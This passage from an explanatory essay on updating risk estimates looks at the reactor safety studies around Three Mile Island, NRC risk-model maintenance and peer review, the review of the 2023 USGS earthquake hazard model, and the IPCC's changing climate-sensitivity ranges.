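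On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Bartel, the accident began when pumps in the secondary cooling loop stopped. The reactor shut down, but the back-up pumps delivered no water. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, although the controls indicated that it had closed, and cooling water escaped through it. As the remaining water began to boil, the main coolant pumps vibrated, so the operators switched them off, and the fuel overheated.

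In the study's terms, the accident was a transient that became a small loss-of-coolant accident, which operators made worse. Rasmussen's team had concluded that transients, small losses of coolant and human error all contributed substantially to the risk, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect this result. The public received no significant dose of radiation, which fits the study's prediction that most core melts would harm few people or none. One accident is only weak evidence for that prediction, but the study had ranked the dangers well.

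The core-melt frequency is harder to judge. The number of reactor-years depends on which reactors are included. Lewis and colleagues gave about 300 for the largest commercial reactors, while the staff's 659 included foreign ones. If the true rate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5% over 500 reactor-years, a round figure between the two counts. It was 1.5% over 300 reactor-years and 3.2% over 659.

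But the study's figure was a median, so the true rate was equally likely to be above or below it. Higher rates add more to the chance of an accident than lower rates take away, and this effect grows with the uncertainty. The table uses the study's assumption that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and treats each stated factor as covering the middle 90% of that curve.

| Belief about the core-melt rate | Chance of at least one melt in 500 reactor-years |
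|---|---|
| Exactly 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% |
| Median 1 in 20,000, uncertain by a factor of 5 | about 4% |
| Median 1 in 20,000, uncertain by a factor of 20 | about 8% |
| Exactly 1 in 2,000 | 22% |

The accident was therefore somewhat surprising, but less so to anyone who had accepted the committee's criticism of the error bounds. It was about nine times more probable if the core-melt rate was 1 in 2,000 than if it was 1 in 20,000. Someone who had given the higher rate a 10% chance and the lower rate 90% should have considered them equally likely after the accident. The accident is stronger evidence against the industry-side claim that the study's mean was 12 times too high. If that were true of the core-melt rate, the chance of a melt by then would have been only about 0.3%.

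Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, judged the study far more favorably in a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes. He thought it had missed no important accident path and its frequencies were more or less right. His opinion carries some weight because he had reviewed the study, although he could not have accounted for paths that nobody has found yet. Regulators were slow to act on some of the study's better results. It identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger in 1975, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988.

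### A second study, and evidence from near-accidents

After the Lewis report and the accident, the NRC paid for research on fires, earthquakes and human error, where the 1975 study had been weakest. It then produced a successor covering five plants, *Severe Accident Risks*, known as NUREG-1150. Critics of the first draft, issued in 1987, objected mainly to how it used expert judgement and presented uncertainty. The NRC revised its expert elicitation by training the experts and recording their reasoning in writing, and published a second draft in 1989.

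The results were going to influence policy on severe accidents, so the NRC wanted a further check that the methods and conclusions reflected current knowledge. In June 1989 it set up a special committee under the federal law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The committee could still affect the final version, which was published in 1990. The Lewis committee, by contrast, had begun work nearly two years after the NRC published and praised the 1975 study.

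Core melts are too rare to provide a steady supply of data, and even a good review cannot fill that gap. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, uses near-accidents instead. Analysts take a real event at a plant, mark the failed equipment as failed in the risk model, and calculate the probability of core damage given those failures. They count the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for some time.

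Suppose that pump A in the invented plant had been broken for six months before anyone noticed, leaving only pump B and the tank to protect the core after a disturbance. The frequency of core damage would have been 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.000001), or about 0.001 a year, so the chance of damage in those six months was about 1 in 2,000, compared with the normal 1 in 200,000 or so. No damage occurred, but the plant had run as much risk in six months as it normally would in about 50 years.

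If such discoveries keep turning up at plants where they should be very rare according to the risk models, they are evidence against those models, and they accumulate decades sooner than enough accidents would. They are especially useful for finding a failure rate that was set too low or two pumps that tend to break together, but less useful for finding a path to damage that the model omits. Analysts use the model to calculate how close the plant came to damage, so if it omits a way for pump B to fail, the near-accident will look safer than it was.

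### Which component matters most

A plant's model may contain thousands of components, and engineers rank them with two standard measures. Write R for the calculated frequency of core damage. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a component is the share of R that would disappear if the component never failed:

FV = (R − R if the component never fails) / R

Its risk achievement worth is the number of times R would increase if the component were certain to fail:

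RAW = (R if the component always fails) / R

For the invented plant, R is 0.0000101 a year, and the results are:

| Component | Chance of failure | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 0.01 | 99% | 99 |
| Pump B | 0.01 | 99% | 99 |
| Tank | 0.000001 | 1% | 9,900 |

Each pump accounts for 99% of the risk because damage through the pumps requires both to fail, so making either one perfectly reliable would remove that whole path. The tank contributes only 1%, but if it failed, the risk would be about 9,900 times as high because nothing backs it up. An engineer trying to make the plant safer should therefore start with the pumps, but the tank should be among the parts inspected most carefully.

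Anyone revising the model also has to ask how well the tank's failure rate of one in a million demands is known. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the total risk nearly doubles. Neither measure accounts for how likely such an error is, but a value-of-information calculation would. The pumps fail often enough to provide data, whereas the tank's figure probably comes from theory or judgement.

The 1975 study covered a component much like this tank: the steel vessel around a reactor core, which has no backup if it bursts. Rasmussen's team judged a burst so unlikely that it added nothing to the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues generally accepted probabilities based on the judgement of experienced engineers, but they feared really large errors for events with which no one had any experience, such as the failure of this vessel.

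The rankings also depend on modelling shortcuts. *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes a common one for plants with three steam generators. Analysts assign all the tube ruptures to one generator and none to the other two. The total is correct, but one generator looks three times as likely to rupture as it is, and the other two look as if they never rupture. This is harmless if only the total is needed, but it becomes an error when a manager uses the same model to decide which generator to inspect.

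### How often to update

Plants change constantly, so a risk model that was accurate when it was built gradually becomes outdated. To find out how long this takes, Paula, Guthrie and Campbell (1992) reviewed seven years of design and procedural changes at Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One in *Scheduling Updates of Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. They concluded that models should be updated at least every five years. Each change had only a minor or moderate effect on the model, but the combined effect was substantial. A comparison of two generations of risk models made about five years apart also showed that a model could become outdated because methods had improved, even if the plant had not changed.

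Paula and colleagues called the five-year limit preliminary. It came from one plant, covered only the frequency of core damage and left out the cost of updating. The more general result is that a team cannot decide whether to update by looking at each change separately, because each one may seem too small to matter.

Under the IAEA procedure, engineers assess each change and log whether it has no effect on the model, can wait for the next update or requires one immediately. Logging all three kinds makes it possible to notice when small changes have added up. The guidance advises against letting unassessed changes accumulate for more than a year, and suggests an audit and a formal amendment every three years even if nothing urgent has come up. According to the guidance, continuous updating would take too much staff time and make it hard to control which version people were using.

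American practice is now somewhat stricter than the Arkansas proposal. Plants typically update their models every two refuelling outages, usually every three to four years. If an operator uses its model to decide which equipment needs the strictest regulatory treatment, federal rules require it to review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two outages.

### Maintenance and upgrades

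The standard that American plants follow, written by the engineering societies ASME and the American Nuclear Society, divides model changes into maintenance and upgrades, and requires a new peer review only for upgrades. Maintenance keeps the model in line with the plant, for example by entering new failure data or a changed procedure. An upgrade introduces a new method, or changes the model's scope or capability in a way that affects the significant accident paths. The standard makes this distinction because sending every update to outside reviewers would be expensive, and most updates contain little for them to examine.

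This division differs from the one between parameter updates and structural revisions. If the operator of the invented plant installs a third pump, the analyst has to add a branch to the fault tree. That is a structural revision, but it would normally be maintenance because reviewers have already approved the way the analyst models pumps. Adopting a new method for estimating common-cause failures is an upgrade, even if the tree stays the same. The reasoning is that peer reviewers approve a method, and their approval covers new facts that analysts handle with the same method. The weakness of this approach is that the operator classifies the change and has an incentive to call it maintenance.

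The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 sets out how an operator can show that its risk model is good enough for a particular decision. An appendix to the NRC inspection procedure *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) traces the guide's history. The first version, issued for trial use, was meant to let licensing staff concentrate on key assumptions and on the parts that peer reviewers had concerns about. It allowed an operator to use either the standard or an industry peer review. Since the second revision, in 2009, an operator has needed a peer review to show that the model meets the standard. The third revision added guidance on reviewing newly developed methods.

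That revision also endorsed NEI 17-07, a peer-review manual from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Reviewers record each shortcoming as a finding. After fixing the problem, the operator can have a separate team of independent assessors confirm the fix and close the finding. The assessors also check whether the fix counts as an upgrade, which would require a peer review of the new method. The peer reviewers are mostly experienced practitioners from the same industry who examine one model for a limited time, whereas a standing committee reviews the American earthquake hazard model.

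### Checking the model against the plant

A model can pass its peer review and later stop matching the plant. Until recently the NRC checked a model when it approved an operator's plan to use it, but had no follow-up inspection. The 2026 procedure, in force since 1 July, adds this follow-up. At most sites, at least two of each year's maintenance inspections should now include a closer look at how the operator keeps its model current. Inspectors compare changes to the plant with the operator's log, check that each upgrade had a peer review and ask why old findings are still open.

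To prepare the procedure, NRC staff visited eight volunteer sites. They judged that the sites were generally keeping their models good enough for the decisions that depended on them, but found some differences between the models and the plants. One plant had two new diesel generators, and its model assumed that either could supply emergency power alone. But the control system required both to be running unless operators overrode it, and the model didn't include the chance that operators would fail to override it. At another plant, a change to the drains had created a route for floodwater between pump rooms, and the model didn't include the failure of the valves meant to block it.

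In a third case, the operator replaced a valve with an identical one and therefore did not check the model. The NRC staff found that the model left out the possibility that the valve could fail to close and divert water from where it was needed. Because the two valves were the same, the omission was probably older than the replacement, and earlier reviewers had missed it. The staff passed these findings on to the operators as potential problems, not formal violations. The eight volunteers may not represent the industry.

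At one site, the latest data ended in January 2016. The operator had postponed an update because it needed its staff to introduce other programmes based on the model. It argued in general terms that new data seldom change such a model much, and concluded that the effect on the core-damage frequency was small. But one of those programmes used the model to decide how long safety equipment could stay out of service, and the operator had not assessed the effect on those times. An assumption that matters little for one decision can be important for another. The procedure applies similar reasoning to how inspectors spend their time. They can give low priority to a repair time that would remain acceptable even after large errors, but should give high priority to one that depends on a new method or a changed key assumption.

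Kim, Jang and Kim (2016) make a related criticism of peer review in *Insights on PRA Review Practices*. They note that reviewers examine the accident paths that a model produces for the plant's normal state. Operators increasingly use the same model for abnormal states, such as when several components are out for repair, and the review guidelines don't require anyone to check those results. They recommend "shaking" the model by assuming that a component is out of service or that an accident has started, then checking whether the results make sense.

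In the invented plant, a reviewer could set pump A to "failed" and expect the risk to rise 99-fold. Suppose the analyst had mistakenly entered a third pump that doesn't exist. The normal calculation would give a low, plausible-looking risk of about once in 5 million years. But with pumps A and B both set to "failed", the plant would still survive 99% of disturbances in the model, and the reviewer would know something was wrong.

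The broader complaint is that peer review tests whether a model conforms to a standard more than whether it is true. The missing valve failure supports this to some extent. But the standard requires more than checking methods and paperwork. As Kim and colleagues describe it, reviewers must sample both significant and insignificant combinations of failures and judge whether they are logically correct and physically meaningful. Reviewers can't compare a frequency of once in 99,000 years with experience, but they can check the model's parts, how they fit together and how the whole model behaves under unusual conditions. The NRC's inspectors can also walk through the plant to check that it has the pumps included in the model.

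## The United States earthquake hazard model of 2023

Outside reviewers examine the national earthquake hazard model at each periodic revision, whereas an American nuclear plant needs a new peer review only when its operator changes the methods or scope of its risk model. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, has produced earthquake hazard models for about five decades. USGS's *2018 United States (Lower 48) Seismic Hazard Long-term Model* followed versions from 1996, 2002, 2008 and 2014. According to USGS's *2023 50-State Long-term National Seismic Hazard Model*, the 2023 revision replaced the 2018 model and the earlier models for Alaska (2007) and Hawaii (2001). Building codes and insurance rates depend on the results.

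### From earthquakes to a probability of shaking

Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model*, describe its two main components. An earthquake rupture forecast lists the earthquakes that could happen and estimates how often each one does. A ground-motion model estimates how hard an earthquake of a given size and distance would shake a particular site. It gives a spread of probabilities, because two similar earthquakes can shake the same place quite differently. For any level of shaking x, analysts combine the two:

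yearly rate of shaking above x = sum over all earthquakes of (yearly rate of the earthquake × probability that it shakes the site harder than x)

If earthquakes strike independently of one another, the chance of such shaking at least once in T years is 1 − e^(−rate × T).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town lies near a fault that produces a magnitude 7 earthquake once in 500 years on average. Each has a 50% chance of shaking the town hard enough to damage houses. Smaller earthquakes strike nearby once in 50 years on average, and each has a 5% chance of doing such damage. The yearly rate of damaging shaking is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 from the fault and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 from the smaller earthquakes. The total rate of 0.002 a year gives a 9.5% chance of damaging shaking within 50 years.

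Engineers use the calculation in reverse, starting from a probability, such as 10% or 2% in 50 years, and looking up the corresponding level of shaking. Shaking with a 10% chance in 50 years recurs about every 475 years, and with a 2% chance, about every 2,475 years. Petersen and colleagues consider their estimates best suited to intervals between about 475 and 10,000 years.

Large earthquakes on a single fault are usually too rare to count, so scientists often estimate how often they occur from how fast the fault's two sides move past each other. A fault that slips 1 millimetre a year and moves 2 metres in each large earthquake should break about once in 2,000 years. To allow for faults that nobody has mapped, the USGS team covers the country with a grid and estimates a background earthquake rate for each point from past earthquakes nearby. This grid serves the same purpose as Kaplan and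 Garrick's "other" category, but it uses far more data. The catalogue for the lower 48 states alone contains more than 66,000 earthquakes.

### Weighing rival models

*Recommendations for PSHA*, a guide to using experts in earthquake hazard studies, notes that experts disagree because limited data often support more than one interpretation. The NRC calls heavy use of expert judgement unavoidable in such studies. Seismologists organise the disagreement with a logic tree, which looks like an event tree but branches on which scientific model is right. Analysts give each model a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one.

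Suppose scientists disagree about the fault near the town. It breaks once in 500 years in a model with 80% of the weight, and once in 100 years in a model with the other 20%. They also use two equally weighted ground-motion models, in which a magnitude 7 earthquake has a 50% or a 30% chance of causing damage. Smaller earthquakes still add 0.001 a year to the rate of damage.

| Fault breaks once in | Chance of damage when it does | Weight | Yearly rate of damaging shaking |
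|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 50% | 0.4 | 0.0020 |
| 500 years | 30% | 0.4 | 0.0016 |
| 100 years | 50% | 0.1 | 0.0060 |
| 100 years | 30% | 0.1 | 0.0040 |

The weighted average is 0.00244 a year, or about once every 410 years. The model with the more active fault has a fifth of the weight but accounts for 41% of that average.

The real tree is much larger. In *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, Field, Milner and colleagues use five models of how fast the western faults slip, six formulas for the size of an earthquake and how far the fault moves, and five options for how readily a rupture jumps from one fault to another. With two further sets of choices, these make 2,250 combinations. The team also removed branches that didn't matter, such as the choice between two alternative fault maps in an earlier California forecast. Switching maps had consistently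 made no important difference to the results, so the 2023 forecast uses only one.

The team bases each model's weight on how well it fits the data and on expert discussion. According to Petersen and colleagues, the team generally weights models equally unless one has a clear advantage. It sometimes gives newer or less-studied models less weight, and it phases out some older ones over several revisions. These practices keep the results steady but delay the effect of new evidence. The weights cover only models that someone has proposed, so for ground motion the team widened the range beyond what those models gave.

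### Why building codes need scheduled revisions

Engineers need one set of figures to design to, and code committees need a fixed version of the hazard model to adopt, so a building code cannot change with every new seismology paper. Field and colleagues hope eventually to maintain a constantly updated research model and issue dated versions of it for building codes and insurance pricing. Revising the model on a schedule also makes the team re-examine parts that no single discovery would have forced it to reopen. The review of Arkansas Nuclear One found that many small changes can add up to a large one.

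The national model leaves out earthquakes that companies cause by injecting wastewater underground, because their rate can change quickly when companies alter what they inject. Thousands of these earthquakes struck the central states, with a peak around 2015. USGS covered them with separate one-year forecasts until 2018.

A revision can also preserve too much of the previous model. The earlier California forecast kept its earthquake rates as close to the previous version's as the data allowed. Field and colleagues think this was defensible as policy but limited the range of possibilities and perhaps anchored the forecast inappropriately. They replaced the constraint with a wider set of branches.

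### The cut-off and the reviewers

For the 2023 revision, the team promised to fully consider models published before 2021. It could choose to use later work, in consultation with its steering committee, if the work was credible and significantly changed the estimated hazard. The team presented the science at more than 25 public workshops, and the public could comment on a draft in April and May 2023.

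The steering committee has nine members, each chosen to cover a region or specialty, such as ground motion in the western states or building codes. According to USGS's *National Seismic Hazard Model Project Steering Committee*, the head of the modelling project selects them, with input from the coordinator of the agency's earthquake programme. They serve renewable three-year terms. USGS asked the committee whether reviewers had examined the model adequately, whether the team had responded properly, and whether the model was fit for release. The committee agreed that the model was suitable for building codes but wanted more documentation and verification for Alaska.

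Two panels examined the components in more detail, but neither could block a decision. The 19-member rupture panel attended eight open briefings, each followed by a closed session. The eight-member ground-motion panel worked from mid-January to mid-April 2023 and answered questions that USGS asked after workshops.

Petersen and colleagues report that some reviewers objected that models arrived late, documentation was inadequate and there was too little time. Some also wanted more discussion of the comments the team had rejected. The team followed the consensus of the panels and project members, and notes that consensus is not the same as unanimity.

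### Why some estimates changed by more than half

*Panel Review of the USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast* (Jordan, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the panel's checks with the developers, including spot-checks of the hazard at key places. The new forecast raised or lowered the hazard by more than 50% in some low-hazard areas. The panel traced most of the main changes to new faults, revised slip rates and updated earthquake catalogues, with changes in method mattering less. The panel judged the main changes scientifically justified for shaking with a return period of 475 years or more.

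Percentages exaggerate changes in hazard where the hazard was low. If a newly added fault is expected to cause damaging shaking 0.0003 times a year, it raises the hazard by 75% in a town where the previous estimate was 0.0004 times a year, but by only 7.5% in a town where it was 0.004.

The team added about 350 western faults, mostly outside California. Earlier versions had left them out because nobody had measured their slip rates at specific sites, so only the background grid could account for their earthquakes. The new forecast assigns them broad ranges, such as 0 to 0.2 millimetres a year, which the slip-rate models then refine. A rough range seems better than leaving out a known fault, but some of the changes therefore rest on weakly supported numbers.

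During the revision, a review team scored the five slip-rate models on 15 measures and recommended weights for them. The developers ran into a problem when they calculated the hazard with these weights, because the average hazard in some places was far above the median. On the King Range fault in northwest California, the median slip rate was 0.014 centimetres a year and the average was 0.84 centimetres. Nearly all the difference came from one model, which had a weight of 10% and a slip rate of 8 centimetres a year.

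Field and colleagues considered using the median throughout, but that would have given users another model to handle. Members of the rupture panel suggested replacing the outliers, which worked well but required some arbitrary choices. The developers instead cut one model's weight from 10% to 2% and another's from 20% to 8%. The share of faults with an average more than twice the median fell from 12% to 5%. The developers also checked that the result agreed with the rejected alternatives.

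Changing weights after seeing the results is risky, because a team may do it to get a more comfortable answer. Here there was an independent reason to change them, because extreme values may be arbitrary. When two unmeasured faults run side by side between GPS stations, a model can often fit the data equally well by assigning fast slip to either one. But Field and colleagues could not rule out that many of the unusual rates were closer to the truth. Even with a 2% weight, the estimate of 8 centimetres a year alone adds 0.16 centimetres a year to the King Range average, more than ten times the original median.

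The rupture panel made eight recommendations for the draft, six for the western states and two for the Cascadia subduction zone off the Pacific Northwest, and USGS adopted all of them. Earlier versions of the model removed aftershocks before calculating the hazard, because the calculation assumes that earthquakes occur independently and aftershocks do not. Field and colleagues explain that the old removal method mostly deleted small earthquakes, whereas more defensible methods delete about half of all earthquakes, including large ones. On the panel's advice, the new version counts aftershocks in its overall earthquake rates. Treating them as independent causes an error that is small at the probabilities building codes use but could matter for shaking that recurs more often.

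The panel's priority for later versions was to make the forecast depend on time. The 2023 model gives a fault the same yearly chance of breaking whether it last broke ten years ago or a thousand. The panel did not think USGS could change this in time for the 2023 release.

### Correcting predictions for the central and eastern states

The ground-motion panel addressed a mismatch that two groups of researchers had found between the 2018 model's predictions and recorded earthquakes in central and eastern North America. The predictions came from combining equations for shaking on hard rock with a separate model of how softer ground changes it. Stewart, Abrahamson and colleagues (2023) report in *Panel Review of Ground Motion Characterization Model in 2023 NSHM* that this combination predicted too much shaking at short periods, which matter most for low buildings, and too little at long periods,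 which matter most for tall ones.

USGS proposed giving a correction a weight of 0.5 and the uncorrected predictions the other 0.5. The panel supported this and thought the correction's weight could be higher. Half seems low, since both groups' data supported the correction and this weight leaves much of a known error in the average. But the size of the misfit varied by region, which is one reason for caution. A smaller advisory group then changed how the correction weighted regional data and how it applied to very hard ground. Moschetti, Aagaard and colleagues (2024) confirm in *The 2023 US National Seismic Hazard Model* that the final version includes an adjustment, with widespread effects on the hazard.

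The panel could not agree on whether to accept a 2021 model of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where thick sediment strengthens long-period shaking and weakens short-period shaking. USGS wanted to give the model a weight of 0.25. The model compares sites on sediment with reference sites elsewhere, but nobody had established how hard the ground was at the reference sites. USGS had tried a wide range of hardness values and found that the choice made little difference. The panel suspected that this was an artefact of the test, which relied on another model whose developers had assumed that shaking changes little over much of that range. A sensitivity analysis can therefore make one assumption seem unimportant because of another assumption used in the test.

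| Advice | What USGS did |
|---|---|
| Rupture panel: eight changes to the draft forecast | Adopted all eight |
| Slip-rate review team: weights for five models | Adopted in part, with much lower weights for two models |
| Ground-motion panel: correct the central and eastern predictions | Adopted, after further changes |
| Ground-motion panel: no agreement on coastal sediment | Included the effect |
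| Ground-motion panel: perhaps leave basin depth near Portland, Oregon, to a research version | Included it |
| Rupture panel: make the forecast depend on time | Postponed |

### "Best available science" and the cost of a cut-off

The steering committee's members explain their standard in *Recommendations on best available science*. The model must perform better than its predecessor, and have no available alternative that could improve it. They also list eight characteristics, including clear objectives, reproducible results, validation, peer review and permanent documentation. In its own list, the rupture panel replaces "objectivity" with "verification" and "validation". The change makes the standard easier to apply, because reviewers can check whether a calculation does what its designers intended and whether its results match observations.

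The requirement that no better alternative be available is hard to reconcile with a deadline for new studies. A study published in 2022 was available in 2023, but the team had no duty to consider it. The argument for a deadline is that reviewers cannot assess a model that keeps changing, and the ground-motion panel had only three months to review the model.

A strict deadline would have excluded many of the most important changes, including the correction of a known error. The new western fault map and all five slip-rate models appeared in 2022, and the coastal sediment model in 2021. The study behind the central and eastern correction was still under revision at a journal when the panel wrote its report. The discretionary clause allowed USGS to keep these changes, but it also gave USGS an advantage, because its own scientists could finish components after the deadline and judge which other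 late work to admit. USGS clarified the policy for the ground-motion panel only in late April, after the panel's work had ended.

A better rule might depend on what the late evidence shows. A new model that adds one more plausible alternative can usually wait for the next revision. There is a stronger case for including evidence that the current model's predictions are wrong, because without it the team would publish estimates it already has reason to doubt.

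### How independent were the reviewers?

Four of the eight members of the ground-motion panel also sat on the steering committee, and another worked for USGS. The rupture panel included five members of the 2020 steering committee and a USGS scientist who co-wrote the overview of the finished model. John Anderson chaired the steering committee and served on both panels. When USGS asked the committee whether the review had been adequate, he and several colleagues were partly judging their own work. Field and colleagues describe the slip-rate review team as "semi-independent", and its leader co-wrote their paper.

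Three members of the ground-motion panel had also helped write the soft-ground model in the poorly fitting combination, and two of them had co-written the study that proposed the correction. Because of these overlaps, approval by both panels and the committee is weaker evidence than three independent approvals would be.

Few people know enough to review the 2023 model, and most of them have worked on parts of it. This overlap did not prevent criticism. The ground-motion panel questioned an assumption in the soft-ground model, which three of its members had helped to write. It also encouraged USGS to replace an older Cascadia model that one of those three, Gail Atkinson, had co-written. The rupture panel included David Schwartz, who had argued in 2018 that the previous California forecast allowed too many ruptures to spread between faults. The panels also published their reports, so outsiders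 can see where USGS departed from their advice. The weakest safeguard was probably the steering committee, because the head of the project it reviews chose its members. USGS could change this without finding more experts.

### Later changes and tests

USGS treats the 2023 release as a "living" model and tracks minor adjustments by version number. Petersen and colleagues give as examples a change to how the correction for the central and eastern United States varies with the hardness of the ground, and earthquake rates for Alaska that agree better with the geological record. A fuller paper on the Alaska model followed in 2024.

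Before release, the team compared the model with the recorded intensity of past shaking and found them consistent. Testing the main results against new earthquakes would take much longer. Shaking that has a 10% chance of occurring at a site in 50 years has only about a 0.6% chance of occurring there within three years. About six of 1,000 sites should experience it in that time, but one large earthquake can shake hundreds of neighbouring sites, so a count of zero or 100 would be weak evidence about whether the model is right. Individual components are easier to test. Moderate earthquakes are far more common than disastrous ones, and each recorded one provides new measurements to compare with the ground-motion equations.

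## Climate sensitivity, an estimate widened in 2013 and narrowed in 2021

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, also revises its estimates every six or seven years, when it reviews the research. One of the most important is equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range, partly because temperature records seemed to show a less sensitive climate. By 2021 scientists had found a fault in their interpretation of those records, and the IPCC raised the bottom of the range above its pre-2013 level.

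### Why the upper end matters

Doubling carbon dioxide holds back about 4 watts of heat for each square metre of the Earth. The planet then warms until it sends an extra 4 watts back to space. If λ is the extra heat it sheds for each degree of warming, then:

climate sensitivity = 4 / λ

Marvel and Webb (2025) attribute most of the uncertainty to λ, which depends on feedbacks. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, so the planet sheds less extra heat per degree of warming. Clouds are the hardest feedback to estimate.

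Because λ is in the denominator, lowering it changes the sensitivity more than raising it by the same amount. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) used the physics of the individual feedbacks to estimate λ at 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The central value gives a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. Raising λ by one standard deviation lowers the sensitivity by 0.8 °C, while reducing λ by the same amount adds 1.6 °C.

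High values also matter more for risk, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. If damage grew with the square of warming, and the sensitivity had a 90% chance of being 3 °C and a 10% chance of being 6 °C, the higher value would account for 31% of the expected damage. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would save 10 trillion dollars on average if governments responded in the best possible way.

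### Four ranges

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | about 3 °C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0–4.5 °C | about 3 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0 °C | 3 °C |

The first range came from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The committee used two early climate models, which gave 2 °C and 4 °C, according to an article by members of the 2020 team on the website Skeptical Science. It kept the average and widened the range to allow for processes that the models neglected. It did not give a probability that the true value lay within the range, whereas the IPCC calls its ranges "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%.

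The 2013 range therefore has the same limits as the 1979 range but a different basis. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, in an explainer republished by Skeptical Science, argues that Charney's committee knew so little that its range should have been far wider. If he is right, scientists learned a great deal in those decades, even though the published range hardly changed.

### What the IPCC did in 2013

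Around 2000, researchers began estimating sensitivity from measured warming. They took the extra heat trapped since the nineteenth century, subtracted the part still flowing into the oceans, and divided the remainder by the warming so far. In round numbers, if the planet had warmed by 1 °C and human activity was trapping an extra 2.6 watts per square metre, with 0.6 of that still heating the oceans, the Earth would be shedding 2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which implies a sensitivity of 2 °C.

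The weakest input is the effect of aerosols, small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. If aerosols offset one more watt than the researchers assumed, the remaining heat falls from 2 watts to 1 and the estimated sensitivity doubles to 4 °C.

Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, note that historical estimates of climate sensitivity were typically lower than estimates from climate models and from the distant past. They add that the IPCC is not allowed to carry out new research, which limited its ability to combine the results statistically. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its sensitivity range to 1.5 °C, left the top at 4.5 °C and gave no best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed.

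### The pattern effect

The historical method assumes that λ stays the same as the planet warms, but λ depends on where the warming happens. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. In recent decades the warm western side of the tropical Pacific has warmed more than the cooler eastern side. This contrast favours low clouds, which reflect sunlight, over the cooler water. Most climate models predict that the east will eventually catch up, which would reduce this cloud cover, so the planet would shed less heat per degree of warming.

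Sherwood and colleagues estimated that the historical pattern had raised λ by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the round-number example, this correction lowers λ from 2 to 1.5 and raises the sensitivity from 2 °C to 2.7 °C. A correction one standard deviation smaller or larger would give 2.2 °C or 3.3 °C.

The temperature records had looked like evidence against a sensitivity of 3 °C or more. The measurements were correct, but once scientists allowed for the pattern effect, the slow warming so far was much less surprising even if long-run sensitivity was high, so the likelihood ratio moved closer to one.

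Widening the range in 2013 was a reasonable response to a conflict that nobody could yet explain. The IPCC kept the higher values, and its range included the later best estimate. Moving the whole range down to match the historical studies would have relied too heavily on the constant-λ assumption.

### Combining three lines of evidence

Sherwood's team of 25 scientists worked under the World Climate Research Programme, outside the IPCC. They grouped the evidence into process understanding (the physics of individual feedbacks), the historical record, and past climates, mainly the most recent ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

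For each group, they worked out how probable the evidence would be at each possible sensitivity. They then combined the results by Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × process likelihood × historical likelihood × past-climate likelihood

The sensitivity has to fit all three groups of evidence. Two lines of evidence can give different ranges without conflicting. If one showed that the sensitivity was above 3 °C and another that it was between 0 and 4 °C, it would be between 3 and 4 °C.

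Multiplication also narrows the estimate when the lines of evidence agree. Sherwood and colleagues approximate the historical evidence, after the pattern correction, as a λ of 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55. Combining this with the process estimate gives a λ of about 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.34, which is narrower than either estimate alone.

They also described what would have to be true for an extreme value to be right, which is useful even to someone who distrusts the probabilities. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C or less would require clouds to counteract warming, contrary to the satellite evidence. It would also require either that aerosols had caused almost no cooling or that the oceans will keep warming very unevenly. Past temperature changes would generally have to be smaller than the geological evidence indicates. A sensitivity above 4.5 °C would also require several surprises,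 but less extreme ones.

### Testing the priors and the evidence

The main calculation estimated a close substitute for equilibrium sensitivity, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. The range for equilibrium sensitivity itself was 2.6 to 4.1 °C. Sherwood and colleagues then repeated the calculation with different assumptions.

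| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Prior uniform in sensitivity | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without cold past climates | 2.6–4.1 °C | 2.3–5.1 °C |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 °C | 2.2–6.4 °C |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Uniform in sensitivity, without process evidence | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

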